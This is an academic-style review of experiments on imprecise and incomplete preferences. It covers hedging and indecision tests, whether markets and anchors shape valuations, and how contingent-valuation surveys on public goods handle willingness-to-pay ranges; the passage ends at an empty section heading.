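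In a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, people changed their answers and, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues recount, were often willing to pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. An indifferent person would not pay for this, and imprecision gives no obvious reason to pay either, but a taste for hedging does. In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the odds of a random device that chose between a lottery and a sum of money, and they varied the sum. People randomised over wide ranges of sums. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that both incomplete preferences and complete preferences that violate independence could produce this behaviour.

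### Ruling out hedging as well

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment that limits hedging. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and offered a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for betting on the larger one. In each of 12 rounds, students gave a single figure or a range as their probability equivalent for a bet on the left shape, and another for a bet on the right. They also chose between the two bets and could randomise. If the computer drew a chance of winning that fell inside a student's range, a coin flip decided whether the student received the bet or that chance. A student who reported a range therefore accepted a coin flip for every chance of winning within it.

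Suppose a student reports a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. At a 54% chance, the student has chosen a coin flip between the left bet and the 54% chance over simply taking the 54% chance, and has done the same for the right bet. If the student has complete preferences, each coin flip must be at least as good as the 54% chance. For someone who likes to hedge, picking one of the two coin flips at random must be at least as good too. But exactly one of the bets wins, so a random pick between them wins half the time whichever shape is larger. The overall chance of winning is

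½ × 50% + ½ × 54% = 52%.

The student would therefore have to consider a 52% chance at least as good as a 54% chance of the same prize. Hedging can't explain that judgment. A student who could not compare the options might accept each coin flip to settle the matter, without judging it at least as good as the 54% chance.

Students reported at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of these, their answers to the three questions did not fit complete preferences, even allowing for a taste for hedging. Students randomised directly between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%, but neither explains the other 30%. Halevy and colleagues regard this 30% as a minimum for incompleteness, since an undecided person's answers may happen to fit a complete preference. However, in about 4 of these 30 percentage points, students gave two single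 figures that fit no model the researchers considered, and these may be errors.

Confusion is another possible explanation. A student who worked out the combined odds would never report a range, because reporting only the midpoint gives a better overall chance of winning. With the midpoint, the student gets the drawn chance when it is high and the bet when it is low, instead of a coin flip between them. Halevy and colleagues assume that students considered each possible chance separately. Poor understanding of the instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause of the results. Among students who answered at least four of five quiz questions correctly on the first attempt, 63% still broke the limits on hedging at least once, compared with 73% overall.

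A comparison between squares and rectangles separates indifference from imprecision more directly. One pair of squares and one pair of rectangles had almost identical areas, and students identified the larger shape about equally often (58% and 55%). For the squares, half of the students gave exactly 50% for both bets, as an indifferent person would, and 32% reported a range. For the rectangles, only 18% gave 50% for both and 54% reported a range. Students had to weigh two side lengths for each rectangle but only one for each square, so indecision seems to depend on how many things a person must weigh as well as on how close the options are.

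### Saying "I don't know"

People in that experiment were unsure about a fact, which shape was larger. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, also looked for doubt about tastes. They had 639 people online compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

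Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers and choose a gamble for them in a question they had not seen. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give one when a guess might lead to a worse choice. This design avoids attaching a coin flip to "don't know", but Halevy and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee honest reports. Participants who wanted to randomise also had no way to convey that through their answers.

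Among participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. People who were sure of the odds were almost as likely to give such an answer as people who were not (36% and 43%), and the share was 37% in further experiments that stated the odds. Vague odds, which Bayrak and Hey propose as the source of imprecision, therefore explain little of it here.

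People seem to have understood the difference between "exactly the same" and "don't know". When they compared two identical gambles, 93% ranked them the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. In another experiment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes. When two gambles were identical, including the hidden amount, 93% again ranked them the same. When the hidden amounts differed, 36% answered "don't know". People also tended to use "don't know" for gambles with very different prizes and "exactly the same" for more similar ones.

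A further check can't distinguish imprecision from indifference because both imply the same pattern. Someone who either can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble or is indifferent between them should not prefer the reference to an improved version of that gamble. When people stated a strict preference between the reference and an improved version, they preferred the improved version 87% of the time after a "don't know" and 89% after an "exactly the same". The small-improvement test would instead measure how often people remained undecided about the improved gamble.

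Nielsen and Rigotti also had everyone make the same comparisons without the last two answers, some before the four-answer version and others after it. In 14% of the comparisons where people stated a strict preference with all four answers available, they picked the other gamble when they had to choose. Nearly everyone (95%) reversed at least one preference this way, and Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incompleteness that people did not report. Ordinary error could easily produce the 95%, because if people had a 5% chance of mistakenly reversing each of about 46 strict preferences, about 91% of them would reverse at least one. Reversals were most common in the questions that other people found hardest to answer, which fits imprecision but also fits people making more errors when gambles are close in value.

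### Slow answers

People might also take longer over a choice when they are unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took 8.8 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.7 seconds to answer "exactly the same" and 10.5 seconds to answer "don't know". Neither of the last two averages differed from the strict-preference average at the 5% significance level. When participants had to choose, they were hardly slower on the comparisons they answered with "don't know" in the other version (7.7 seconds, against 7.6 for strict preferences).

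Halevy and colleagues found larger differences, with a median time of 48 seconds for the rectangles and 39 seconds for the squares. But comparing rectangles takes more calculation, and setting the two ends of a range takes longer than setting a single figure. A slow answer may therefore reflect effort, a close comparison or the way the person has to respond.

### Which signs exclude indifference best?

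The strongest sign of imprecision is repeatedly accepting a coin flip between two options while one of them improves, because an indifferent person could do so at one level of improvement at most. Halevy and colleagues' version of this test is better than Cettolin and Riedl's because it can also rule out hedging. The next strongest sign is postponing a choice despite a bonus for committing, but this test relies on a single small bonus, which an indifferent person might overlook. Paying for a random choice also rules out indifference, but it is better evidence of a taste for randomising than of imprecision.

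Deferring a choice of headset is weaker evidence because it cost so little on average. "Don't know" answers cost nothing directly, so they rule out indifference only if people use the words as the researcher intends. The comparisons of a gamble with itself suggest that most people do. Changed answers and slow answers are the weakest evidence, because indifferent people have no reason to repeat an earlier answer, and in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment they were less than a second faster than people who said they didn't know.

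## Do experience and markets narrow the range?

Participants in most of these experiments never found out whether a different answer would have served them better. Outside the laboratory, people often trade the same kind of good many times and see how each trade turns out. If they are unsure of its value only because the task is new, practice should narrow the imprecision range. But their answers could also become steadier for other reasons, so steadier answers alone don't show that they have learned what the good is worth to them.

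### Three predictions

Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals in 1979, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but do not always act on them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice, feedback and incentive, they discover what they want. If so, their range of uncertainty should shrink towards an existing value.

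In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) set out the rival shaping hypothesis, that people adjust their valuations towards the market prices they see, even if those prices have no bearing on what a good is worth to them. Beraldo, Filoso and Stimolo (2014) cite substantial evidence of this adjustment in both buying and selling prices. People's valuations may settle, but the level at which they settle depends on the prices they saw.

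Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) describe a third possibility in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They argue that considering an irrelevant number (an anchor) just before stating a value can strongly influence a person's first valuation, which then becomes a precedent for later ones. The person will consistently pay more for a better wine than for a worse one, but the general price level is arbitrary.

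These accounts need not apply equally to every good. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences for things new to them.

Suppose Marta, whose range for her gamble runs from £20 to £28, could sell it repeatedly in either of two markets, one where the price is usually about £21 and one where it is usually about £27. If she has a value to discover, she should end up asking the same amount in both. If market prices shape her answers, she should end up near £21 in the first and near £27 in the second. If an anchor fixed her first answer, she should stay close to that answer in both. A further test is to take her out of the market, where she has no prices to look at. A discovered value should still guide her there, although an arbitrary habit might last too.

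### What a market can correct

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that the most credible way for a market to improve people's answers is market discipline, in which people correct mistakes that have left them worse off. They studied auctions in which everyone in a group owns the same gamble and states an asking price. The median asking price becomes the market price. People who asked for less sell at that price, and the others keep the gamble.

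If v is what the gamble is really worth to someone, a is their asking price and p is the market price, a mistake costs them something in only two cases:

a ≥ p > v, or v > p > a.

Someone who asks more for a gamble than it is worth to them may keep one they should have sold, and someone who asks less may sell one they should have kept. But a person who values a gamble at £10 and asks for £15 loses nothing if the market price is £20, because they sell it for £20 anyway, or if the price is £8, because they were right to keep it. Market discipline therefore works only on people whose value or asking price is close to the market price.

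Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, extend this reasoning to people with an imprecision range. Such people are sure they have made a mistake only if

a ≥ p > U, or L > p > a.

If Marta asks for £33 and the market price is £30, she is sure she should have sold, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the market price is £25, she can't be sure she made a mistake, whatever she asked for. Five people with her range could settle at any price from £20 to £28. Market discipline can bring their asking prices back into the range, but it gives them no reason to narrow it.

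### Buying and selling prices

The gap between buying and selling prices seems at first to support the idea that people discover their preferences through experience. Loomes and colleagues recount that several experimenters found the gap shrank when people took part in repeated auctions. John List also found that it was smallest among the most experienced traders in a sports card market.

Many of these experiments used second-price auctions. In the buying version, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is above the median bid in any group of more than three. In the selling version, the market price is the second-lowest asking price, which is below the median. If people drift towards the prices they see, bids will rise and asking prices will fall, so the gap between them will close even if nobody has discovered anything about their own preferences.

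In an experiment reported in 2001, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler auctioned coffee mugs in groups of ten. With second-price auctions, buying prices rose and selling prices fell. With ninth-price auctions, in which the market price is below most bids or above most asking prices, buying prices fell and selling prices rose. The discovered preference hypothesis does not explain why the direction changed with the auction rule. Shaping is not always strong. List and Shogren found only a small effect when they auctioned sandwiches that carried different risks of food poisoning, and none when participants had fuller information about the sandwiches.

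Loomes and colleagues avoided the bias by using the median as the market price. They also looked separately at the people whose answers set that price. If everyone else drifts towards the median, the median doesn't move, so shaping can't explain a change in it. In their experiment, 175 students bought and sold a $-bet with a 19% chance of £18 and a P-bet with an 81% chance of £4. Each auction had six rounds, and after all the auctions the students chose between the two bets.

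| Measure | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Standard reversals and counter-reversals, from selling prices | 49 and 10 | 42 and 19 |
| Standard reversals and counter-reversals, from buying prices | 39 and 10 | 41 and 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank for both bets. Among the people who set the market price, it fell from £1.65 to 20p for the $-bet and from 38p to 15p for the P-bet. Neither final gap was significantly different from zero, although a small gap could have gone undetected with only 33 groups. This is good evidence that market discipline removed at least part of what caused the gap.

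The auctions did not remove preference reversals. The total number hardly changed, and standard reversals remained much more common than counter-reversals. The students had been through 48 rounds of auctions for gambles before they chose between the bets, and many of them still chose the bet they had priced lower. If they had discovered what the bets were worth to them, that knowledge should have carried over to their choices.

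Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two inconsistencies have different causes. People may ask for too much and offer too little because they would bargain that way elsewhere, and they can learn that this works against them in an auction. But if they set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, they won't learn from the auction that the result is too high. In terms of imprecision, people may learn not to use one end of the range when buying and the other end when selling, without becoming any surer of the value.

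Loomes and colleagues conclude that market experience did not reduce imprecision, because the differences between selling and buying prices still varied about as much from person to person. That evidence is indirect, since a person with a fixed bargaining margin could have a very narrow range. However, the number of students who gave the same buying and selling price for the P-bet rose from 34 in the first round to 51 in the sixth. For the $-bet, it was 20 in both rounds. Practice may therefore have made some people more precise about the P-bet, whose value was easier to judge.

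Earlier evidence on reversals was more favourable to markets. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less frequent and less lopsided over a series of second-price selling auctions. But participants' asking prices also followed the market prices they had seen. Because those prices were low, and valuations of the $-bet had more room to fall than valuations of the P-bet, this shaping could account for at least part of the improvement.

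In two experiments, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*) found strong evidence that people bid less after a bad outcome, but little sign that they adjusted their bids towards earlier prices. With just enough experience, the usual preference reversals disappeared, but with more, the opposite pattern replaced them. If the experiments had stopped when the usual reversals disappeared, participants would have appeared to have discovered consistent preferences, when they were in fact moving from one inconsistency to another.

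### Why a money pump settles little

Some experimenters have taught people consistency more forcefully with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to a person but together leave them worse off. Suppose someone values the $-bet at £6 and the P-bet at £3 but prefers the P-bet in a direct choice. The experimenter sells them the $-bet for £6, swaps it for the P-bet, and then buys the P-bet back for £3, leaving them with no bet and £3 less than they started with.

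In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made participants lose money when their preferences reversed. As Loomes and colleagues recount, people quickly stopped making reversals and also avoided them with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that people who had faced such losses also made fewer reversals in imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. The improvement lasted after the losses stopped, as the discovered preference hypothesis predicts.

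But these people lost money for being inconsistent, not for being wrong about what a bet was worth to them. The person in the example could avoid the loss by valuing both bets at £3, by valuing both at £6, or by choosing the $-bet. All three work equally well, so the one they adopt need not reflect an underlying preference. Someone with wide imprecision ranges could easily give consistent answers without becoming more certain of any of them.

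Cherry and Shogren gave another reason for doubt in 2007. They taught people about money pumps using only hypothetical examples, and reversals became less common even though nobody had lost any money. With or without real losses, the training mainly lowered people's valuations of the $-bet, and it also tended to lower their valuations of other gambles with a small chance of winning. This suggests that people learned a rule of thumb, perhaps to avoid putting a high price on a long shot. Loomes and colleagues also point out that consumers rarely encounter such obvious money pumps except in confidence tricks, so the experiments provide little evidence about what people learn in ordinary markets.

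### The same gamble at different prices

Isoni and colleagues tested this more directly by exposing similar groups to different prices and seeing whether their answers converged. In the first part of their experiment, 204 students each owned a gamble with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, worth £3.45 on average. Before the first round of a selling auction, they predicted the market price in another group by picking one of five listed price bands. For half of the students, the list began with "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle, while for the other half it began with £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle.

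The lists gave the students no information about the gamble but still affected prices. The median asking price in the first round was £10.05 among students who saw the high list and £5.40 among those who saw the low one. The average market price started at £10.19 in the high groups and £6.90 in the low groups, and after eight rounds it had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38. The difference in pounds had shrunk by about two fifths, but the price was still 45% higher in the high groups, compared with 48% at the start.

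Eight rounds might not have been enough for prices to settle. Isoni and colleagues therefore estimated where the prices were heading and got £6.35 and £4.75, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. They also asked for a second prediction before the final round, which could have renewed the effect of the lists, but the prices already differed significantly in the seventh round.

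In the second part, Isoni and colleagues exposed people to market prices without market discipline. Some students owned a poor gamble, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9. They traded in groups where others owned much better gambles, so the market price was always between £7 and £9. Nearly all of these students sold their gamble in nearly every round, at a price far above its average payout of £3.40, so they had no costly mistakes to correct.

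Over eight rounds, the average asking price among owners of the poor gamble rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In control groups where everyone owned the poor gamble, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of a good gamble, worth £12.60 on average, saw the same market prices, which were low for them. They reduced their asking prices by about 80p, compared with 20p for owners of a good gamble in the control groups.

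Isoni and colleagues then moved the students into new groups where everyone owned the same gamble. Before seeing any new prices, owners of the poor gamble cut their average asking price from £5.67 to £5.35. The median fell from £6.45 to £5.40, which undid about half of its earlier rise. The students seem to have sensed that they had been asking for too much. The drop is the experiment's best sign of an underlying preference, because it appeared as soon as they left the old market and can't have been a reaction to new losses.

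However, the effect of the old prices never wore off completely. After eight rounds in the new groups, the average market price of the poor gamble was £4.42, compared with £3.68 in the control groups. For the good gamble, it was £10.33, compared with £10.93. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and each test compared 12 groups of each kind. Owners of the poor gamble who were still selling it also raised their asking prices more than twice as often as they lowered them, even though they probably had no mistake to correct.

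These results fit neither simple discovery nor unlimited shaping, and Isoni and colleagues suggest instead that people have real but imprecise preferences. On this account, market prices can pull answers a long way, and market discipline then brings them back only until people are no longer sure they are making a mistake. The price at which the market settles can still depend on irrelevant past prices.

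### Arbitrary first numbers

In the first of their six experiments, Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products.

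The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.09. For the better of two wines, the averages were $37.55 and $11.73. Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the other. They ranked similar products consistently but had little idea how much to pay for them.

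In the second experiment, Ariely and colleagues made sure people knew what they were valuing by first playing them an unpleasant 30-second sound. They asked some of the 132 participants whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question with 50 cents. All participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time. The average was 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents with no question. Across the six experiments, they found that experience with a good did not reduce the influence of the anchor, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it either.

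The size of the effect is much less certain than these averages suggest. The correlation between students' digits and their prices was between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on the product. With 55 people, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.54. Some later replications of anchoring found a weaker effect or none, and *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) discusses this subject. In *Anchors Away*, Alevy, Landry and List (2008) also object that scholars often generalise anchoring to markets without specifying when it would make a meaningful difference there.

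Ariely and colleagues explain anchoring with something very like an imprecision range, although anchoring is often cited as evidence for the constructed-value view. In their example, a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 is inside both ranges, so she could answer either way. If she happens to agree to buy the average wine for $25, she has set a precedent, and to be consistent with it she must now value that wine at $25 to $30 and the rare one at $25 to $50. If she refuses, her range for the average wine becomes $5 to $25.

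Either answer narrows her range, but neither reveals a value that she had before. A researcher who measured the range only at the end would find someone with fairly precise and orderly preferences, and might wrongly conclude that she had discovered preferences she already held. Narrowing is therefore weak evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis unless people who started with different anchors reach the same valuations.

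In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report a more extreme kind of doubt. In some cases, people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. Such a person's range would have to extend from paying for the experience to demanding payment for it. The imprecision view allows a range this wide, but the person would then have very little core preference.

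### Do anchors stay within the range?

On the imprecision view, an anchor should be able to move Marta's answer anywhere between £20 and £28, but not to £33. Isoni and colleagues make a weaker claim. In their model, error and bias can push an answer outside the range until market discipline brings it back. To decide between these claims, researchers would have to know people's ranges before showing them an anchor or a market price. They did not ask for those ranges in the experiments described above.

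The published averages do allow a rough check. If anchors can't move answers out of the range, nobody who sees a high anchor will answer above their upper limit, and nobody who sees a low one will answer below their lower limit. When researchers assign anchors at random, it follows that, apart from sampling error,

average answer after a high anchor − average answer after a low anchor ≤ average width of the range.

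For the unpleasant sound, the difference was about 20 cents, or 40% of the midpoint between the two averages. That is not unusual, since the average width of the range for one of Cubitt and colleagues' gambles was 42% of the average payout. For the poor gamble in Isoni and colleagues' experiment, the largest difference between the average asking prices of the shaped and control groups was £1.84, or about 26% of the permissible range. This is about as much as ranges of the usual width would allow. After market discipline returned, the difference fell to 77p, or 11%.

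The keyboard result is harder to reconcile with the imprecision view. The top and bottom fifths differed by almost $40, more than the midpoint of their averages ($36). For imprecision to explain this, the students would have had to be much less sure what the keyboard was worth than Cubitt and colleagues' participants were about gambles. They may have been, because a gamble has its highest and lowest prizes printed on it and a keyboard has no obvious highest price. But each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

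Passing this check doesn't prove that answers stayed within the range, because some people could have gone well beyond their limits while others did not move. For a proper test, a researcher would record each person's range, wait long enough for them to forget the limits they gave, and then ask for a value after showing them an anchor far outside the range. The test would need a comparison group with no anchor, since some people's answers would fall outside their earlier limits anyway. The researcher should also measure the range again afterwards. If Marta has seen an anchor of £45 and now reports that she is unsure up to £35, a selling price of £33 falls within her new range. But she was previously sure that she would rather have £30 than the gamble, so the anchor would have changed her core preference.

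## What changes when surveys on public goods accept a range as an answer?

Markets can correct people's prices only for things that people buy and sell. To value public goods such as cleaner seawater or a safer junction, governments can use contingent valuation, a survey method that describes an improvement and asks people what they would pay for it. When the survey asks for one number, the estimated value depends partly on which point people pick in their imprecision range. Some researchers therefore let people give the whole range as their answer.

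### Why public goods should produce wide ranges

Håkansson (2007) recounts in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Valuation Uncertainty* that the economist Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed valuing public goods by survey, a method now called contingent valuation, in 1947. These surveys became prominent in the United States in the 1980s, when government agencies gained the power to sue for environmental damage. In Britain, the transport laboratory TRL reports that the Department of Transport has valued road deaths since 1988 by what people would pay to reduce their risk. The proposed figure was £500,000 per death, including direct economic costs. The OECD notes that contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies.

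When people are unsure by a few pounds what they would pay for a policy, the estimate of its total value can vary widely. Suppose a safety measure reduces the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so that it prevents one death on average. If each person would pay £5, preventing that death is worth £500,000 to the group. If each person is unsure whether they would pay £2, £10 or something in between, it could be worth anything from £200,000 to £1 million.

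Such doubt is to be expected because most people have never paid separately for cleaner seawater, have no shop price to compare it with, and would never find out whether they had paid too much. They also have to settle several things at once. Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, mentions their attitude to the payment scheme, their sense of responsibility and their ability to pay. Someone may be certain that a river should have more salmon but unsure whether they should be the one to pay.

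Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1997), in *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation*, found that people's values for road safety were both imprecise and insensitive to the size of the safety improvement. Wide ranges make this insensitivity possible. A person whose range is £20 to £80 for a small improvement and £25 to £100 for a larger one can answer £50 to both without contradicting anything they are sure of. But imprecision doesn't explain why the average fails to rise, since people could also give a higher answer for the larger improvement. If the limits of people's ranges hardly change when the improvement gets larger, it is doubtful that they measure its value.

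### Ways to report doubt

In 1993, a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended asking people to say yes or no to a project at one stated price. The panel thought people were more used to such decisions and that open-ended questions encouraged them to exaggerate. Dubourg and colleagues objected that the panel's guidelines might rely too heavily on people having precise preferences. Someone who is unsure about paying £20 has to answer a yes/no question as if they were sure.

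The simplest remedy is to add a "don't know" answer. Another is to ask respondents, after the yes/no question, how certain they are on a scale from 0% to 100% or from 1 to 10. With either method, the researcher learns about a respondent's doubt at one price, but not the prices at which that doubt begins and ends.

A payment ladder lists a series of rising amounts. People tick the amounts they would definitely pay, cross those they definitely would not, and leave the rest blank. The highest tick is the lower limit of the range and the lowest cross is the upper limit. Welsh and Poe (1998) developed a more detailed version, the multiple bounded question, in *Elicitation Effects in Contingent Valuation*. For each amount, people say how certain they are that they would vote for the project at that price, typically choosing from "definitely yes", "probably yes", "not sure", "probably no" and "definitely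 no". Svedsater attached numbers to the middle answers, such as "75 per cent sure", so that people would interpret the words in the same way.

In *A new valuation question*, Håkansson let people write down what they would pay as either a single sum or a range, without giving them a list of amounts.

### What people answer

In *What's it worth?*, Hanley and Kriström used a payment ladder to ask residents of Ayr and Irvine, two towns on the south-west coast of Scotland, how much more they would pay in water rates to bring the local beach up to the European Union's guideline standard for bathing water. The survey took place in the winter of 1999–2000. In Ayr, where 351 people gave usable answers, the lower limit of the range averaged £8.84 and the upper limit £15.64. For the 432 people in Irvine, the averages were £5.26 and £9.21. The upper limit was about 75% above the lower one in both towns.

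Hanley and Kriström report that 781 of the 783 people gave a range, but this overstates how many were in doubt. About 36% had an upper limit of zero, so at most about 500 people can have given a range wider than a single value. A payment ladder also produces ranges when people express no doubt. If it lists £10 and then £15, and someone ticks the first and crosses the second, the researcher knows only that their value is somewhere from £10 to £15.

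Håkansson's format avoids this problem because people can give an exact sum just as easily as a range. In 2004, she sent 1,785 people in Sweden a survey in this format, asking what they would pay to increase the number of wild salmon reaching their spawning grounds in the Vindel River, and 66% responded. Of those willing to pay something, about 55% gave a range. That is close to the share Bayrak and Kriström found for ordinary goods such as chocolate, so people may not be much more likely to give a range for unfamiliar goods, though their ranges could still be wider.

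The Scottish results offer some support for a link with familiarity. People who had lived in the area longer gave narrower ranges, although the relationship was significant only at the 10% level. Hanley, Kriström and Shogren (2009), in a paper also titled *Coherent Arbitrariness*, further examined what determines the gap between the two limits. *Bidding Behavior given Point and Interval Values in a Second-price Auction* (Banerjee and Shogren, 2013) summarises that work as showing that many people preferred to state a range, especially if they were less familiar with the good.

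Hanley and Kriström suggest a different reason for leaving an amount blank. A tick may mean that someone would pay the amount whatever their circumstances when the bill arrives, and a cross that they would refuse whatever their circumstances. A blank may mean that their decision would depend on those circumstances, such as what else they could do with the money. Answers outside the range would then be independent of context, as the imprecision view requires. But a person could have an exact value for every set of circumstances and still leave a row blank, because the survey didn't tell them which set to assume.

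### From ranges to an average

To compare an improvement with its cost, a researcher needs the average value per person. The usual statistical approach assumes that each person has an exact value somewhere within the range they reported. Let F(x) be the share of the population whose value is at most x. The probability that a randomly chosen person's value lies between L and U is F(U) − F(L), so that is what a range from L to U contributes to the likelihood, the probability of obtaining all the answers. With n respondents, the researcher looks for the F that maximises

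log[F(U₁) − F(L₁)] + log[F(U₂) − F(L₂)] + … + log[F(Uₙ) − F(Lₙ)].

Someone who states an exact sum contributes the probability of that sum to the likelihood. Hanley and Kriström used a version of this estimator that assumes no particular shape for the distribution F. Among people willing to pay something, it gave a median of about £15 in Ayr and £7.50 in Irvine. Taking the midpoint of each person's range gave higher medians, £17.50 and £9. Ekstrom (2010) studied an estimator of this type for surveys that mix exact sums with ranges.

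Three invented respondents illustrate how the method treats vague answers. The first would pay between £10 and £30, the second exactly £20, and the third between £0 and £50. The likelihood is highest if everyone in the population has a value of £20, because all three answers are then certain to be correct. The estimated average is therefore £20. The second respondent's exact answer determines the estimate because it falls within the other two ranges. If that answer had been £12, the estimate would have been £12.

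This is reasonable if people who report ranges value the good much as others do, and if the limits they choose reveal only that their value lies somewhere in between. Håkansson found some support for the first assumption. In almost all of her sub-samples, the average of the exact sums fell between the average lower and upper limits of the ranges, though this test is easier to pass when the ranges are wider. The second assumption is harder to check. If the third respondent said "£0 to £50" but would nearly always have paid £45, the calculation would not reflect that.

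### Deciding without an exact average

A researcher can also avoid assuming where in the range each person's value lies. The average value is then somewhere between the average of the lower limits and the average of the upper limits.

| Respondent | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | £10 | £30 |
| Second | £20 | £20 |
| Third | £0 | £50 |
| Average | £10 | £33.33 |

Suppose these three people are the whole community, and the authority approves a project if its total benefit exceeds its total cost. A project costing £8 a head passes because the average value is at least £10, and one costing £35 a head fails because the average is at most £33.33. A project costing £25 a head could pass or fail, since the average could be above or below £25. A researcher who reported only the likelihood estimate of £20, or the average midpoint of £21.67, would reject the £25 project without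 revealing that the answers were also compatible with approving it.

In a real survey, a larger sample reduces the sampling error in both averages, but it doesn't bring the average lower limit any closer to the average upper limit, so it may never settle a case like the £25 project. Helping the least certain people make up their minds might settle it. If the third respondent narrowed their range to £0–£10, the highest possible average would fall to £20 and the project would fail. If they narrowed it to £40–£50 instead, the lowest possible average would rise to £23.33, still too low to approve the project.

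When the cost lies between the bounds, the authority needs another rule. It could approve only projects that pass at the lower limits, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to spend the money. For environmental protection, it could instead put the burden on those who would allow the damage. The survey can't determine which rule is right.

Håkansson's study shows how wide the bounds can be in practice. She estimated that raising the number of salmon from 3,000 to 4,000 a year was worth between 96 and 517 million kronor to Swedish society, although people's ranges may not account for all of that spread. One way to help the salmon is to divert water away from a hydroelectric power station. The lost electricity typically cost more than the estimated benefit, so she could tentatively conclude that this was not worthwhile, despite the wide bounds. A cheaper method, such as a new fish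 ladder, would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate if it cost less than 96 million kronor. At 300 million, the answer would depend on which estimate the authority used.

Håkansson's respondents were also willing to pay only a little more for 9,000 salmon than for 4,000. She suggests that this may be because most Swedes seldom visit the river and mainly value knowing that the salmon are there. If so, the small difference reflects a real preference rather than a failure of the survey.

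### What should count as a yes?

Answers to multiple bounded questions are harder to turn into limits. Suppose someone answers "definitely yes" at £5, "probably yes" at £10, "not sure" at £20 and £50, and "definitely no" at £100. If only "definitely yes" counts as a yes, their value is between £5 and £10. If "probably yes" also counts, it is between £10 and £20. If "not sure" counts as well, it is between £50 and £100. The researcher's choice of what counts as a yes can therefore change the estimated value tenfold.

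Welsh and Poe compared their multiple bounded format with a yes/no question, an open question and a payment card, on which people pick the highest amount they would pay. The values from their format covered the range of values from the other three. This fits the idea that each standard format shifts people's answers, but only among amounts they do not firmly reject. The support is limited, because a wide enough span between the strictest and most generous counts would cover almost any result.

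Vossler (2003), in *Multiple bounded discrete choice contingent valuation*, used the payment card to find out which way of counting the answers is best. With data from three earlier studies, he concluded that people who answer "definitely yes" or "probably yes" would say yes if they could not express doubt, and that the others would say no. This gives researchers a reason to count "not sure" as a no when they want to predict answers to an ordinary survey. The result doesn't show what people would actually pay, or that an unsure person prefers to keep the money.

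Evans, Flores and Boyle (2002), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Modeling Multiple Bounded Uncertainty Choice Data*, treat each answer as a probability of paying rather than as a yes or no. In Vossler's account of their main model, "probably yes" means a 75% chance, "not sure" 50% and "probably no" 15%. They found that moderate changes to the two "probably" figures made little difference in their data. However, they kept "not sure" at 50% throughout, so they didn't test the most contentious figure.

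Vossler proposes using the "not sure" answers to set the limits. The person in the example would have a range from £10, their highest "probably yes", to £100, their lowest "no". Broberg and Brännlund (2008) likewise give less certain people wider ranges. Both approaches preserve people's uncertainty in the data, but if the researcher then uses the likelihood method, the estimate again assumes that every range contains an exact value.

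All of these methods also assume that a person's answers at different prices are related. In 2003, Alberini, Boyle and Welsh estimated that the correlation between those answers was only 0.06, almost as if a different person had answered each row. If that were right, the distance between someone's highest yes and lowest no would mean very little. The figure surprised them, and they suspected an estimation problem. Vossler's results suggest treating the answers as perfectly correlated, as if one underlying value produced them all.

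### Do people report ranges to save effort?

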